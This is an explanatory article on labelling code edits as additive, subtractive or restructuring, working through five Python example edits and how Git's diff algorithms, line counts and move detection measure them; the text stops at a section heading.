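# Classifying code edits as additive, subtractive or restructuring

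## The three kinds of edit and five examples

An edit to a program can add code, remove code, or rearrange existing code. Many edits do only one of these, but others combine two or three. Software tools have trouble even with some edits of a single kind. For example, when a function moves from one file to another, the usual line-by-line diff shows a deletion in the first file and an addition in the second. Researchers have tried to tell the kinds apart with measures ranging from line counts to comparisons of the parsed program, and these measures can disagree about the same edit.

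An additive edit mainly adds code that has no counterpart in the old version. A subtractive edit mainly removes code that has no counterpart in the new version. A restructuring edit mainly moves, merges, splits or renames existing code.

Most of the difficulty in applying these labels comes from the words "counterpart" and "main". A counterpart is the same piece of code in the other version, though it may have a different place, indentation or name. If an edit renames a variable that occurs in forty lines, all forty new lines have counterparts, so the edit is restructuring even though every one of those lines has changed. "Main" requires judgment because few edits are entirely of one kind. Merging two functions usually takes a little new code to join them, and adding a feature usually changes a few old lines, so somebody has to decide which part of the edit outweighs the rest. Some edits,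 such as changing 1.2 to 1.25 in a formula, fit none of the labels well because they don't add, remove or move anything.

### Why anyone wants the labels

Part of the interest in classifying edits this way comes from psychology. In *People Systematically Overlook Subtractive Changes*, Adams, Converse, Hales and Klotz (2021) gave 1,585 people eight tasks that could be solved by adding or removing things. Of 94 people who had to make a grid pattern symmetrical, 73 added squares, 18 removed squares and three rearranged the existing squares, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*.

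In another experiment, a single Lego block standing on one corner of a wide pillar held up a roof over a figurine. The researchers offered people a dollar to make the roof stable and charged ten cents for each piece they added. Removing the block cost nothing and let the roof rest flat on the pillar, but only 40 of 98 people did it. In a second group, who were told that removing pieces was free, 60 of 99 did. Adams told UVA Today, the University of Virginia's news site, that people in both groups knew that removal was free when quizzed, and that the reminder only brought the option to mind. This is fairly good evidence that people overlook subtraction rather than considering and rejecting it, although a reminder can also come across as a hint.

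In *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) only partly confirmed the earlier results. They found that children aged nine and ten overlooked subtraction more often than adults did.

Similar claims have been made about language models. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) compares people with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on a grid task and a text-summary task, and finds a stronger preference for adding in the models. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often keep code that developers remove.

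In their psychology research, Uhler and colleagues call a solution additive if the result has more components than the original and subtractive if it has fewer. They discarded answers that left the number of filled squares or words unchanged, which is reasonable for a grid. But programmers often rearrange code, and without a separate label for this, those edits have to be labelled additive or subtractive, or discarded. For instance, if every moved function is counted as new code, a programmer or model that reorganises a lot will look like one that adds a lot.

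### Version pairs, commits, diffs and trees

Nearly all the measures use a version pair, which consists of the files before and after the edit. The typing, undoing and pasting in between are usually lost.

Many projects keep their versions in Git, a version-control system that records history in commits. A commit is a snapshot of the whole project, as GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) explains, although people often picture it as a bundle of changes. It also contains a pointer to the snapshot or snapshots before it and a message in which the author can describe the commit's purpose. Git's official glossary discourages the word "changeset" because Git stores states rather than changes.

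A diff describes how to turn the old version of a file into the new one. Git computes it on request by finding the files that differ between two snapshots, which need not be adjacent in the history, and comparing those files line by line. Git does not record renames. It infers them during the comparison by matching files that have disappeared with files that have appeared. Cutting and pasting a function produces the same old and new versions as deleting it and retyping it elsewhere, so no measure based on those versions can distinguish the two.

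Most diff tools for code review compare lines of text. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024) list the drawbacks: such a diff contains only additions and deletions, with no separate operation for an update or a move, and a line of text is not a natural unit of a program. The alternative is to compare syntax trees, which are the trees of declarations, statements and expressions that a parser builds from source code. If a function contains a loop, the loop is below the function in the tree, and the statements inside the loop are below the loop. The tree omits blank lines. Nesting determines the shape of the tree, whereas a line diff shows it only as indentation.

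The last basic term is refactoring, a change to the structure of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged. Martin Fowler, who did much to popularise the word, complained in *Refactoring Malapropism* (2004) that programmers had begun to use it for any reorganisation. He defines restructuring as any rearrangement of the parts of a whole, and refactoring as one technique for it, which proceeds in small steps that each preserve behaviour. By his definition, people who leave a system broken for two days while they "refactor" it are not refactoring. The label "restructuring edit" follows the broader sense, so it covers edits that change behaviour as well as edits that preserve it. Conversely, an edit can pass for refactoring without being a restructuring edit. For example, deleting a function that nothing calls leaves behaviour unchanged, but the edit is subtractive.

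### Shape, purpose and behaviour

The terms additive, subtractive and restructuring describe what an edit did to the code, not why somebody made it or whether it changed the program's behavior. For example, a bug fix can add a missing check, delete a faulty one, or move a line that was on the wrong side of a loop.

Researchers have sorted edits by purpose for decades, mostly into corrective, perfective and adaptive maintenance. *Corrective* has always meant fixing faults, but the other two terms have changed meaning. According to *Towards Software Analytics* (2019), perfective work in Swanson's 1976 scheme includes support for new features, while Mockus and Votta in 2000 classed new features as *adaptive* and used *perfective* for restructuring code to accommodate later changes. A high share of perfective commits may therefore mean many new features in one study and much restructuring in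 another.

Programmers have a scheme called Conventional Commits, in which each commit message opens with a type such as "feat" (a new feature), "fix" or "refactor". The "refactor" type is an unreliable label for an edit's shape, because the types record what the author took the edit to be, and authors differ. In *ComBeautify*, Raj, Tandon and colleagues (2026) searched more than 20 million commits for routine tasks. Among those that updated the outside libraries a project depends on, 46,850 had the type "chore", 17,462 "fix", 5,072 "build", 731 "feat" and 131 "refactor". The scheme also mixes types that give a purpose with types that give the kind of file, such as "docs" and "test", as *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) points out. It allows only one type per commit, however many things the commit does.

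Many commits contain more than one kind of edit. Researchers call a commit tangled if it combines unrelated or loosely related changes. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) reviews earlier studies. One found 297 tangled commits among 1,296 bug fixes from eight projects, and another found that 140 of 498 file changes in bug-fixing commits contributed nothing to the fix. Refactoring can be tangled too, and *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) uses the term "impure" for refactoring done at the same time and in the same place as other modifications.

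In *Boosting Automatic Commit Classification Into Maintenance Activities By Utilizing Source Code Changes*, Levin and Yehudai (2017) tested how well the shape of an edit predicts its purpose. They labelled 1,151 commits from 11 open-source Java projects by hand as corrective, perfective or adaptive, in Mockus and Votta's sense. A program then broke down each commit using 48 change types, such as "statement inserted" or "class removed". Classifiers given only the change types identified the purpose correctly for 49 to 54% of commits, depending on the algorithm. Classifiers given only words from the commit messages were correct for about 69%. Always guessing "corrective" would have been correct for about 43%. Inserted, updated and deleted statements were the most common change types for all three purposes.

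So an edit's shape gives some information about its purpose, but not much. The study is old and covers one language, and counting 48 change types is cruder than reading the code. The purposes were also hard to label. Levin and Yehudai at first agreed on only 79% of the labels for a sample of 110 commits, and reached 94.5% after comparing their guidelines.

The kind of edit also doesn't determine how much the program's behaviour changes. Adding a function that nothing calls yet has no effect a user could notice, while deleting one short condition can change every result the program gives. Restructuring is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, but programmers sometimes change it by mistake when they move code.

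### The five example edits

The examples are in Python, where indentation shows which lines belong to a loop or a condition. All five start from the same file, orders.py, which has 13 lines:

```python
def invoice_total(order):
    total = 0
    for item in order.items:
        if item.active:
            total += item.price * item.qty
    return round(total * 1.2, 2)

def quote_total(order):
    total = 0
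    for item in order.items:
        if item.active:
            total += item.price * item.qty
    return round(total, 2)
```

Both functions go through an order's items, skip the inactive ones and add up price times quantity for the rest. The invoice function then multiplies the sum by 1.2, which would correspond to a 20% tax. Both round the result to two decimals.

Edit 1 merges the duplicated code. A new function, subtotal, holds the shared loop, and the two old functions call it. The file now has 12 lines:

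```python
def subtotal(order):
    total = 0
    for item in order.items:
        if item.active:
            total += item.price * item.qty
    return total

def invoice_total(order):
    return round(subtotal(order) * 1.2, 2)

def quote_total(order):
    return round(subtotal(order), 2)
```

A careful reader would call this edit restructuring. The loop in subtotal is the counterpart of both old loops, and the new material (a header, a return and two calls) only connects the pieces. Since both old loops have a counterpart, losing one copy doesn't make the edit subtractive, though someone who cares mostly about the amount of code might call it that. Both old functions return what they returned before, so the edit is also a refactoring in Fowler's sense, and a common kind. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite Aalizadeh's analysis of 346,000 cases in which developers moved code into its own function.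 In a quarter of them, the developers aimed to remove existing duplicates.

Edit 2 moves quote_total. The function and the blank line before it leave orders.py, which keeps only the six lines of invoice_total, and the function appears unchanged in a new file, quotes.py:

```python
def quote_total(order):
    total = 0
    for item in order.items:
        if item.active:
            total += item.price * item.qty
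    return round(total, 2)
```

This is almost certainly restructuring, since every line of the function has an exact counterpart. Behaviour stays the same as long as other parts of the program now import quote_total from quotes.py. The example omits those import lines.

Edit 3 deletes quote_total and the blank line, so orders.py ends up exactly as it does after Edit 2. The new file, coupons.py, is another matter:

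```python
def find_coupon(code, coupons):
    wanted = code.strip().upper()
    for coupon in coupons:
        if coupon.code == wanted:
            return coupon
    return None
```

The new function looks up a discount coupon by its code. Like the deleted function, it has six lines, one loop and one condition, but the two share no lines and do unrelated things. The program can no longer total a quote, and any code that still calls quote_total will fail.

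Edit 3 is best described as mixed, a subtractive edit and an additive edit that happen to share a commit. It is not restructuring, because neither function has a counterpart. Whether it is mainly subtractive or mainly additive is debatable, since the definitions go by main effect and the two halves are about the same size. A reader who knows that the shop has stopped giving quotes may see mainly a removal, and a reader who has been waiting for coupons may see a new feature, but both are judging the edit by its purpose rather than its shape. Splitting the commit in two would give each half a clear label.

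Edits 4 and 5 answer the same request, that quotes should count inactive items too. Both leave invoice_total alone. Edit 4 removes the check from quote_total and moves the line under it one step to the left:

```python
def quote_total(order):
    total = 0
    for item in order.items:
        total += item.price * item.qty
    return round(total, 2)
```

This edit is subtractive because it removes the condition and changes only the indentation of the line beneath it. It changes behaviour, as the request requires, because quotes for orders with inactive items are now usually higher. Its author could call it a bug fix or a feature, depending on whether anyone had meant quotes to skip those items.

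Edit 5 keeps the check and puts a new condition in front of it:

```python
def quote_total(order):
    total = 0
    for item in order.items:
        if order.include_all:
            total += item.price * item.qty
        elif item.active:
            total += item.price * item.qty
    return round(total, 2)
```

In Python, "elif" means "else if", so the second check applies only when the first one fails. A careful reader would most likely call the edit additive, because the old check and the old sum are still there, and the function has gained a condition and a second copy of the line that adds to the total.

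"Additive" seems a better label for this edit than "restructuring", because the new condition is what changes the program's behaviour and no code was removed to make room for it. However, the second copy does have a counterpart, the line it duplicates. On a strict reading, only the new condition has no counterpart, so someone could describe the whole edit as a rearranged branch.

People can also dispute whether Edit 5 does the same job as Edit 4. Edit 5 counts inactive items only for orders whose include_all setting is true, and another part of the program has to supply that setting. A team whose customers rely on the old quotes might prefer Edit 5 for that reason, but it leaves the old rule in the file, so it wouldn't suit a team that wanted the rule gone.

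## Counting added and deleted lines

The simplest way to measure an edit is to count the lines it adds and deletes. The command `git diff --numstat` prints both numbers for every changed file. Edit 4, which removes the check for inactive items, adds one line and deletes two (+1/−2). Edit 5, which puts a new condition in front of that check, is +3/−1. Edit 1 merges duplicated code, Edit 2 moves a function, and Edit 3 replaces a function with an unrelated one, but all three are +6/−7.

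The net line delta is the number of added lines minus the number of deleted lines. It is −1 for Edits 1 to 4 and +2 for Edit 5. The gross change is the sum of the two numbers, which is 13 for Edits 1 to 3, 3 for Edit 4 and 4 for Edit 5. Both figures depend on a diff, and a diff program often has several correct diffs to choose from.

### How a line diff works

A diff program looks for lines it can treat as unchanged, then counts every other old line as deleted and every other new line as added. The unchanged lines form a common subsequence, meaning they appear in the same order in both files, though other lines can stand between them. The original Unix diff program, by Hunt and McIlroy, looked for the longest common subsequence, because more unchanged lines means fewer changes to report. There can be more than one longest subsequence. For example, if a file with the lines a, b becomes b,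 a, the program can keep either line, and in both cases it reports one addition and one deletion.

In *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (1986), Myers treated the search as a shortest-path problem on a grid called the edit graph. The old file runs along the top and the new file down the side. At point (x, y), the program has processed the first x old lines and the first y new lines. A step to the right deletes an old line and a step down adds a new one, and each counts as 1. If the next old and new lines are equal, the program can also step diagonally, which keeps the line and counts as 0. The route with the lowest total from the top left corner to the bottom right is a shortest possible diff.

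Glodny (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge*, gives the cost as a recurrence. With D(x, y) for the lowest cost of reaching a point, it is:

```
D(0, 0) = 0
D(x, y) = D(x−1, y−1)                       if old line x equals new line y
D(x, y) = 1 + min(D(x−1, y), D(x, y−1))     otherwise
```

On the top and left edges of the grid there is only one neighbour to come from.

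For Edit 4, Git first sets aside the identical lines at the start and end of the file. That leaves two old lines (the check and the line that adds to the total) and one new line (the same addition with four fewer spaces in front). Neither old line equals the new one, so there are no diagonal steps. D(1, 0) is 1, D(2, 0) is 2 and D(2, 1) is 3, for two deletions and one addition. If the program ignores whitespace, the second old line equals the new one, so D(2, 1) equals D(1, 0), which is 1, and the edit is a single deletion.

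Filling in the whole grid takes too long for big files. Myers's algorithm instead works out how far it can get with no edits, then with one, then with two. For each diagonal of the grid, it stores only the furthest point reached so far. To allow one more edit, it starts from the furthest point on a neighbouring diagonal, takes one step right or down, then moves diagonally for as long as the lines match, which doesn't count as an edit. When it first reaches the bottom right corner, it has used the smallest possible number of edits. The running time is at most proportional to the combined length of the files times the number of edits, so the method is fast when two versions are similar.

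Git's default algorithm is a version of this one with shortcuts for large differences, so it occasionally returns a diff longer than necessary. The option `--minimal` is supposed to turn the shortcuts off. Glodny found that it left one on, which affected about 1.3% of the diffs in Git's own history. He wrote a fix that came out with Git 2.50 in 2025.

### Patience and histogram

The shortest diff can be hard to read. Blank lines and closing brackets occur throughout a program, and a diff algorithm looking for the longest list of unchanged lines can keep one that two unrelated blocks happen to share, so the blocks appear interleaved. Git offers two algorithms, patience and histogram, that try to avoid this.

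Bram Cohen devised the patience diff algorithm. It finds the lines that occur exactly once in each file, such as function headers, and treats as unchanged the longest sequence of them that appears in the same order in both files. It then repeats the process in each gap between these lines, where a line that recurs elsewhere in the file may be unique. If a gap has no shared unique lines, it uses Myers's algorithm there.

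Histogram also favours rare lines but doesn't require unique ones. It counts how often each line occurs in the old file, then goes through the new file and extends each matching line up and down into the largest block that is the same in both files. It replaces its best block so far when it finds one that is longer or contains a rarer line. It then splits both files at the best block and repeats the process on either side. Pearce, who wrote the algorithm, stated in *Implement HistogramDiff* that it behaves identically to patience when the files share unique lines. Glodny disproves this with a commit from Git's source code for which patience finds the shorter diff, even though all the lines in question are unique.

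The count for Edit 1 depends on the diff algorithm. Myers's algorithm keeps six lines, made up of the four lines of the old invoice loop (now in subtotal), a blank line and the header of quote_total. This gives a count of +6/−7, and Histogram gives the same count. Patience starts from the two headers that are unique in both versions, invoice_total and quote_total. The new subtotal function comes before both headers, so its loop can no longer match anything. Patience therefore keeps only the two headers and a blank line, which gives +9/−10.

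That diff is arguably easier to follow, since it shows a new function at the top and two shortened function bodies. But its gross change is 19 instead of 13 for the same two versions of the file. The net delta is −1 in both diffs.

### The net delta is stable and gross change is not

This is no coincidence. Suppose a file goes from n lines to n′ lines and the diff program matches c of them. Every old line is either matched or deleted, and every new line is either matched or added, so:

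```
deleted = n − c
added   = n′ − c

added − deleted = n′ − n
added + deleted = n + n′ − 2c
```

In the first result, c cancels out, so the net delta is the same for every correct diff and can be computed from the lengths of the two files alone. The second result, which Myers gives in his paper as the length of an edit script, does contain c, so gross change falls by two for every extra line the program matches.

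The same is true for a commit with many files, where n and n′ are the total line counts, and for a diff that ignores whitespace, which only makes more lines match. Ignoring the indentation change in Edit 4 reduces its gross change from 3 to 1 but leaves its net delta at −1.

An example from a PostgreSQL mailing list shows how much the choice of diff algorithm can affect gross change. A seven-line file has three identical lines of a's, three identical lines of b's and a last line, xyz, which somebody moves to the top. Git's default algorithm counts +1/−1. The patience algorithm treats xyz as unchanged because it is the only unique line, so it reports the other six lines as deleted above xyz and added again below it, for a count of +6/−6.

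Glodny describes the same problem in the histogram algorithm. When one line moves from the top of a file to the bottom, the algorithm may treat that line as unchanged and mark the rest of the file as changed. In Glodny's example, comparing the same two versions in the opposite order gives the short diff, because histogram counts occurrences only in the old file. An edit and its exact reversal can therefore have different gross changes. Glodny constructed the example but also saw the behaviour in real commits, particularly when a block of code had moved.

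Histogram had another fault that inflated the counts. After choosing its matches, Git shifts groups of changed lines up or down to make the diff tidier, and with histogram this could leave identical lines on both sides of a change. In *xdiff*, a proposed fix for Git, Chin (2025) gives two seven-line files whose diff counts as +1/−1 with the default algorithm and +3/−3 with histogram. The fix found such lines 24 times in 7,000 commits from seven projects, with 20 of the 24 in two projects.

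### How often the algorithms disagree

In *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (2019), Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto tested whether the choice of diff algorithm matters to researchers who count lines. They first reviewed studies published from 2013 to 2017 and found 52 that had used Git's diff or log commands to extract data. None had considered any algorithm but the default.

They then ran both Myers's algorithm and histogram on every modified file in every main-branch commit of 14 open-source Java projects. Both runs ignored whitespace and changes consisting only of blank lines. The number of added or deleted lines differed in 0.8% to 6.2% of files, depending on the project. The share of commits with at least one such file was higher, at 1.7% to 8.2%, because a commit can contain several files. In other files, the two algorithms gave the same counts but marked different lines.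 When those files are included, the results differed in 2.8% to 13.9% of commits.

Two of the researchers compared the algorithms' diffs for a random sample of 377 changes to judge which algorithm was better. They preferred diffs that did not mark unmodified lines as changed and that kept lines that changed together in one place. For the 243 changes to code, they judged histogram better in 62.6% of cases and Myers's algorithm better in 16.9%, and found no difference in the rest. The two algorithms performed about equally well on comments and text files. The researchers therefore recommend histogram for studying code.

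It is decent evidence, and the two raters agreed fairly well. But all 377 changes came from files on which the algorithms disagreed, and for the great majority of files the choice makes no difference. A more readable diff can also be longer. Nugroho and colleagues discuss an example in which a developer moved a condition into a new method. Histogram shows this clearly with 13 changed lines, while Myers's algorithm shows it confusingly with 11.

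Glodny measured diff sizes in 163,974 file comparisons from Git's own history. Histogram produced a longer diff than necessary in 1.73% of them, patience in 1.56% and Git's default in 1.54%. These diffs were only about 5% longer than the minimum on average. A whole file therefore rarely appears to change, at least in this project, although a single such file can dominate a commit's total.

The choice of diff algorithm doesn't affect the net delta. A study that uses gross change should name its algorithm and use it throughout, because Git's default may change. Git's manual page *diff-algorithm-option* lists Myers as the default in version 2.53. But in *blame*, a 2025 change that lets users choose the algorithm for Git's line-history command, Delpeuch mentions a long-standing interest in switching to histogram, perhaps around Git 3.0.

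### From counts to labels

The crudest rule for labelling an edit uses the sign of the net delta, which is the number of lines added minus the number deleted. The edit is additive if the delta is positive and subtractive if it is negative. A delta of zero might count as restructuring, but few real reorganisations add and delete exactly the same number of lines.

Another rule uses the deleted share, which is deleted lines divided by gross change. A low share suggests an additive edit, a high share suggests a subtractive one, and a share near one half suggests restructuring. Whoever applies the rule has to choose the cutoffs, for example 40% and 60%.

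A classifier can also measure the balance between the counts by dividing the smaller by the larger. It labels an edit as restructuring if the balance is near 1, and otherwise uses the net delta to label it as additive or subtractive. The balance can be calculated from the deleted share, so it adds no new information.

| Edit | A careful reader's label | Added/deleted | Net delta | Deleted share | Balance |
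|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, merge duplicates | restructuring | +6/−7 | −1 | 54% | 0.86 |
| 2, move a function | restructuring | +6/−7 | −1 | 54% | 0.86 |
| 3, delete one function, add another | mixed | +6/−7 | −1 | 54% | 0.86 |
| 4, remove a check | subtractive | +1/−2 | −1 | 67% | 0.50 |
| 4, ignoring whitespace | subtractive | +0/−1 | −1 | 100% | 0 |
| 5, add a condition | additive | +3/−1 | +2 | 25% | 0.33 |

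The sign of the net delta labels Edits 4 and 5 correctly and labels every other edit subtractive. It also doesn't account for the size of an edit, so one that adds 500 lines and deletes 501 gets the same label as one that deletes a single line.

The deleted share classifies the edits more accurately. With cutoffs of 40% and 60%, Edit 4 is subtractive, Edit 5 is additive, and Edits 1 to 3 are restructuring. Only Edit 3 is misclassified. However, if the upper cutoff were 70%, Edit 4 would count as restructuring unless the diff ignored whitespace.

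Changing the cutoffs cannot fix the label for Edit 3. It has the same two counts as Edits 1 and 2, so any rule that uses only those counts must give all three the same label. Edit 2 moves a function and Edit 3 deletes one, but line counts cannot distinguish them because moved code is counted twice, once as deleted and once as added.

The deleted share and the balance are also unstable, for the same reason as gross change. Every match that an algorithm misses adds one line to each count, which brings the counts closer together in proportion. A needlessly long diff therefore makes an edit look more like restructuring. Suppose the person who moved xyz to the top of the seven-line file also wrote two new lines at the bottom. Git's default algorithm counts +3/−1, so the deleted share is 25% and the edit is classified as additive. Patience counts +8/−6, so the share is 43% and the edit is classified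 as restructuring, although the net delta is still +2.

### Modified lines

Even with a fixed algorithm, modified lines cause errors, because a line diff records each one as a deletion and an addition. Changing the tax factor in invoice_total from 1.2 to 1.25 counts as +1/−1, and renaming a variable that occurs in forty lines counts as +40/−40. The balance rule classifies both edits as restructuring, which is correct only for the renaming.

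Some tools try to pair each modified line with its old version. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) mention two earlier ones, ldiff and LHDiff, and present their own, *BDiff*. BDiff starts from Git's diff and compares the deleted and added lines within each block of changes to find updated lines. It also looks for lines that were split or merged. To find a split, it checks whether an old line exactly equals several consecutive new lines joined together. This avoids false matches, but it misses any split that comes with another change, such as an extra comma.

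Splits matter because automatic formatters produce many of them. A formatter that breaks one long line into three gives a count of +3/−1. Edit 5 has the same count but changes what the program does.

### Indentation and reformatting

If a programmer puts twenty existing lines inside a new condition, all twenty are indented further. The diff counts 21 added lines and 20 deleted, which looks like a thorough reorganisation, although only one line is new. Lu and colleagues found a similar case in the history of Black, a formatter for Python. Git shows 13 added lines and four deleted, but the developer had mostly put a three-line block under an "if" and a copy of it under an "elif".

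Git's -w option ignores all whitespace when comparing lines, which reduces the twenty-line example to +1/−0. The -b option ignores only changes in the amount of whitespace, so it will match a line that goes from eight spaces to twelve but not one that goes from none to four. Neither option helps when a formatter changes the line breaks, since Git still compares the files line by line. A researcher can avoid this problem by running the same formatter on both versions before comparing them.

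Ignoring whitespace can hide changes in what a Python program does, because indentation is part of the program. The last line of find_coupon, the function that Edit 3 adds, is "return None", and it runs after the loop has gone through all the coupons. If it were indented one more level, it would run inside the loop, and the function would return None as soon as a coupon didn't match. With -w, Git would report no change. The setting is still sensible for measuring how much code an edit adds or removes, but a count of zero doesn't mean that the edit changed nothing.

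### Blank lines and comments

An edit that deletes a ten-line comment and adds two lines of code has a net delta of −8, so it is subtractive under the sign rule even though the program has more code than before. This is an error if the classification is meant to track what the program executes, since comments do nothing when it runs, but not if it is meant to track how much people have to read and maintain.

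Git can ignore changes that consist entirely of blank lines, or changes in which every line matches a given pattern, such as the leading # of a Python comment. Both options apply only to whole blocks of changed lines. In Edit 2 the blank line before quote_total is deleted together with the function, so Git still counts it, and the result is −7 with or without the blank-line option. Git also counts a changed comment at the end of a line of code as an ordinary modified line.

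These options also affect the net delta, which may no longer equal the difference in length between the two files because the diff leaves out some changed lines. The net delta can then depend on the diff algorithm, which determines whether a blank line ends up in its own block or next to changed code. It is safer to strip blank lines and comments from both versions before comparing them.

### Generated files and tests

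Many projects contain files that are generated by tools. A lockfile lists the exact version of every outside library a project uses, including the libraries that those libraries need. Adding one library can change a single line in a hand-maintained file and hundreds of lines in the lockfile. If Edit 4 shared a commit with a lockfile update of +300/−40, the commit's total would be +301/−42, which would look like a large additive edit even though Edit 4 is small and subtractive.

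Git can't generally detect which files a program generated, but it can exclude chosen files or folders from a diff. The list of exclusions has to suit the project, and somebody has to check it, because a generated file with an unusual name can add more changed lines to the count than all the handwritten code in a month of commits.

Tests raise a similar problem, except that people write them and they are worth counting. A careful programmer who made Edit 4 would probably add a test to confirm that quotes now include inactive items. With an eight-line test in a separate file, the commit counts +9/−2 and is additive by both the sign rule and the deleted share. Without the test, the same change to the program would be labeled "subtractive". Since --numstat lists each file separately, it is easy to total production code and tests separately and base the label on the production total.

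## Finding lines that were moved or copied

A line diff shows moved code as a deletion and an addition because the lines it marks as unchanged must be in the same order in both versions. If two blocks of code swap places, the diff can mark only one of them as unchanged. When code moves to another file, the diff can't mark any of it as unchanged because Git compares one pair of files at a time.

Move detectors therefore add a second step. They look for deleted and added lines with the same text, in any order and often in different files. Copy detectors also have to search the unchanged lines, since the original usually stays where it was.

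The second step can remove most of what a reviewer would otherwise read. *RAID* (2021) presents a code-review tool that lines up moved functions with their old versions, which reduced the median number of changed lines to review from 14.5 to 2. In the paper's data, 71.8% of moved functions went to another file, and the rest moved a median of 41 lines.

### Git's options

The option `--color-moved` makes Git show moved lines in their own colours. Git's manual describes several modes. Plain mode marks any added line whose text the edit deleted elsewhere, and any deleted line whose text it added elsewhere. Blocks mode marks only blocks with at least 20 alphanumeric characters, to avoid chance matches. In Edit 1, the header `def invoice_total(order):` moves down the file and has exactly 20 such characters, so it qualifies. The header of `quote_total` has only 18, so it would not qualify on its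 own.

Lines normally have to match exactly, including their indentation. With the setting `allow-indentation-change`, Git ignores whitespace at first, then groups lines into a block only if the whitespace changed by the same amount on each line. If a programmer puts twenty lines inside a new condition, Git can recognise all twenty as moved.

These options only change the colours, and `--numstat` still counts a moved line twice. The counts do change when Git detects that a whole file was renamed or copied. With `-M`, Git pairs a deleted file with a new one if they are at least 50% similar, and counts only the differences between them. With `-C`, it also looks for copies of files that the same commit modified. A further option searches unmodified files too, but it is slow on large projects.

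Neither option detects Edit 2 at the default threshold of 50%. Git doesn't treat orders.py as renamed because the file still exists, and quotes.py is only about 49% of the size of the old orders.py (161 bytes out of 331). With a threshold of 40%, Git would treat quotes.py as a copy of orders.py with seven lines removed. The commit's line count would then be +0/−14 instead of +6/−7, and its net delta would change from −1 to −14, because Git would have compared the old orders.py with both the new orders.py and quotes.py.

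File matching can also fail on big reorganisations. After some quick checks, Git compares every remaining new file with every possible source, but it skips this step if there are too many files.

In `git blame`, which shows the commit each line came from, the options -M and -C follow individual lines that moved within a file or came from another file. In a diff, -M finds only renamed files, although *Source Code Hotspots* (2026) describes -M in a series of diffs as tracking relocated blocks. The study's own line tracker records a moved block as dead lines and newly added ones, so moving code makes its lines seem short-lived.

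The command `git diff --dirstat=changes`, which shows how changes are distributed among a project's folders, gives little weight to lines rearranged within a file. It doesn't discount moves between files, so it wouldn't help with Edit 2. The alternative setting, `--dirstat=lines`, counts rearranged lines in full, as Git's ordinary counts do.

### Subtracting the moved lines

Once a detector has found m pairs of matching lines, correcting the counts is simple:

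```
residual added   = added − m
residual deleted = deleted − m
moved share      = 2m / (added + deleted)
```

The 2 is there because the diff counted each moved line twice, once as a deletion and once as an addition. Subtracting m from both counts leaves the net delta unchanged.

Edits 2 and 3 both add six lines and delete seven, but the correction for moved lines separates them. In Edit 2, all six added lines match deleted ones, so m is 6, the moved share is 12/13 (92%), and the residual is one deleted blank line. In Edit 3, no added line matches a deleted one, so m is 0 and the residual is still +6/−7.

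| Edit | Added/deleted | m | Residual | Moved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, merge duplicates (Git's default diff) | +6/−7 | 1 | +5/−6 | 15% |
| 1, merge duplicates (patience) | +9/−10 | 4 | +5/−6 | 42% |
| 2, move a function | +6/−7 | 6 | +0/−1 | 92% |
| 3, delete one function, add another | +6/−7 | 0 | +6/−7 | 0% |
| 4, remove a check (ignoring indentation) | +1/−2 | 1 | +0/−1 | 67% |
| 5, add a condition | +3/−1 | 0 | +3/−1 | 0% |

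The correction helps much less with Edit 1. Git's default diff keeps one copy of the loop as unchanged and deletes the other, so only the header of invoice_total can match, and merging the duplicates still looks like deleting code and writing new code. Patience diff deletes both copies of the loop and adds one, which gives four matches but leaves the second copy unmatched. Matching both old loops to the new one would require a many-to-one mapping, which some tools that compare syntax trees can produce.

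The residual for Edit 1 is the same with both algorithms. If a line occurs a times in the old version and b times in the new one, the diff and the move detector can together pair at most the smaller of a and b, and a detector that pairs every identical line reaches that number however many the diff had already kept. The choice of diff algorithm therefore affects the moved share but not the residual.

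This works only if each line has at most one partner, which Git's colouring doesn't require. With the patience algorithm, plain mode would colour both old copies of the loop in Edit 1 as moved, so eight deleted lines would count as moved but only four added ones.

A high moved share doesn't always mean restructuring. Edit 4 has a moved share of 67% because two of its three changed lines are the same line with different indentation. The third is a deletion, and this residual is a better guide to the edit's type.

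### Chance matches and edited lines

Exact matching makes errors in both directions. Suppose the new function in Edit 3 counted an order's items and, like the deleted function, began with `total = 0` and `for item in order.items:`. Those two lines would match, and the moved share would be 4/13, or 31%, although the functions do unrelated things. Git's 20-character minimum wouldn't rule out the match, because the two lines together have 25 letters and digits.

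Suppose the person who moved quote_total in Edit 2 had also renamed its parameter from order to quote. The header and the first line of the loop would no longer match. The moved share would drop from 92% to 62%, with a residual of +2/−3, even though every line still has a counterpart.

Some detectors accept similar lines as well as identical ones. *Refactoring-aware Block Tracking in Commit History* (2024) explains that ldiff compares ranges of deleted and added lines by the words they contain. ldiff can also do this across files. BDiff compares lines by their Levenshtein ratio, which is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one line into the other, and accepts pairs with a ratio above 0.6.

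BDiff searches the deleted lines for moves and the whole old version for copies. Lu and colleagues require a block to have at least two non-blank lines, because single-line moves produced too many false matches. They also don't count lines that contain only something like a closing bracket. If several matches compete for the same lines, BDiff chooses the combination with the lowest total cost. The cost of a moved or copied block is:

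```
edits / length + (1 − context similarity) / 10 + distance / 100
```

"Edits" starts at 2 for a move and 3 for a copy, and increases if the block also changed. In practice, blocks rank by length, longest first, then by how similar their surroundings are, then by how close together they are.

To test BDiff, Lu and colleagues made 3,000 files with random changes, so that they knew the right answers. BDiff identified about 83% of both the moved and the copied blocks, compared with 99.6% of the added lines. The main causes of error were mistakes in the underlying diff and similar pieces of code in the same file. The test probably overstates BDiff's accuracy, since the random changes followed BDiff's own rules about block size. BDiff also compares code only within a single file, so it can't recognise the move in Edit 2.

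*CodeMapper* (2025) describes a tool that follows a chosen piece of code from one version to the next. The tool searches for a move only if Git's diff marks the whole piece as deleted. This saves work, but a single line kept by chance can prevent the search.

### GitClear's seven operations

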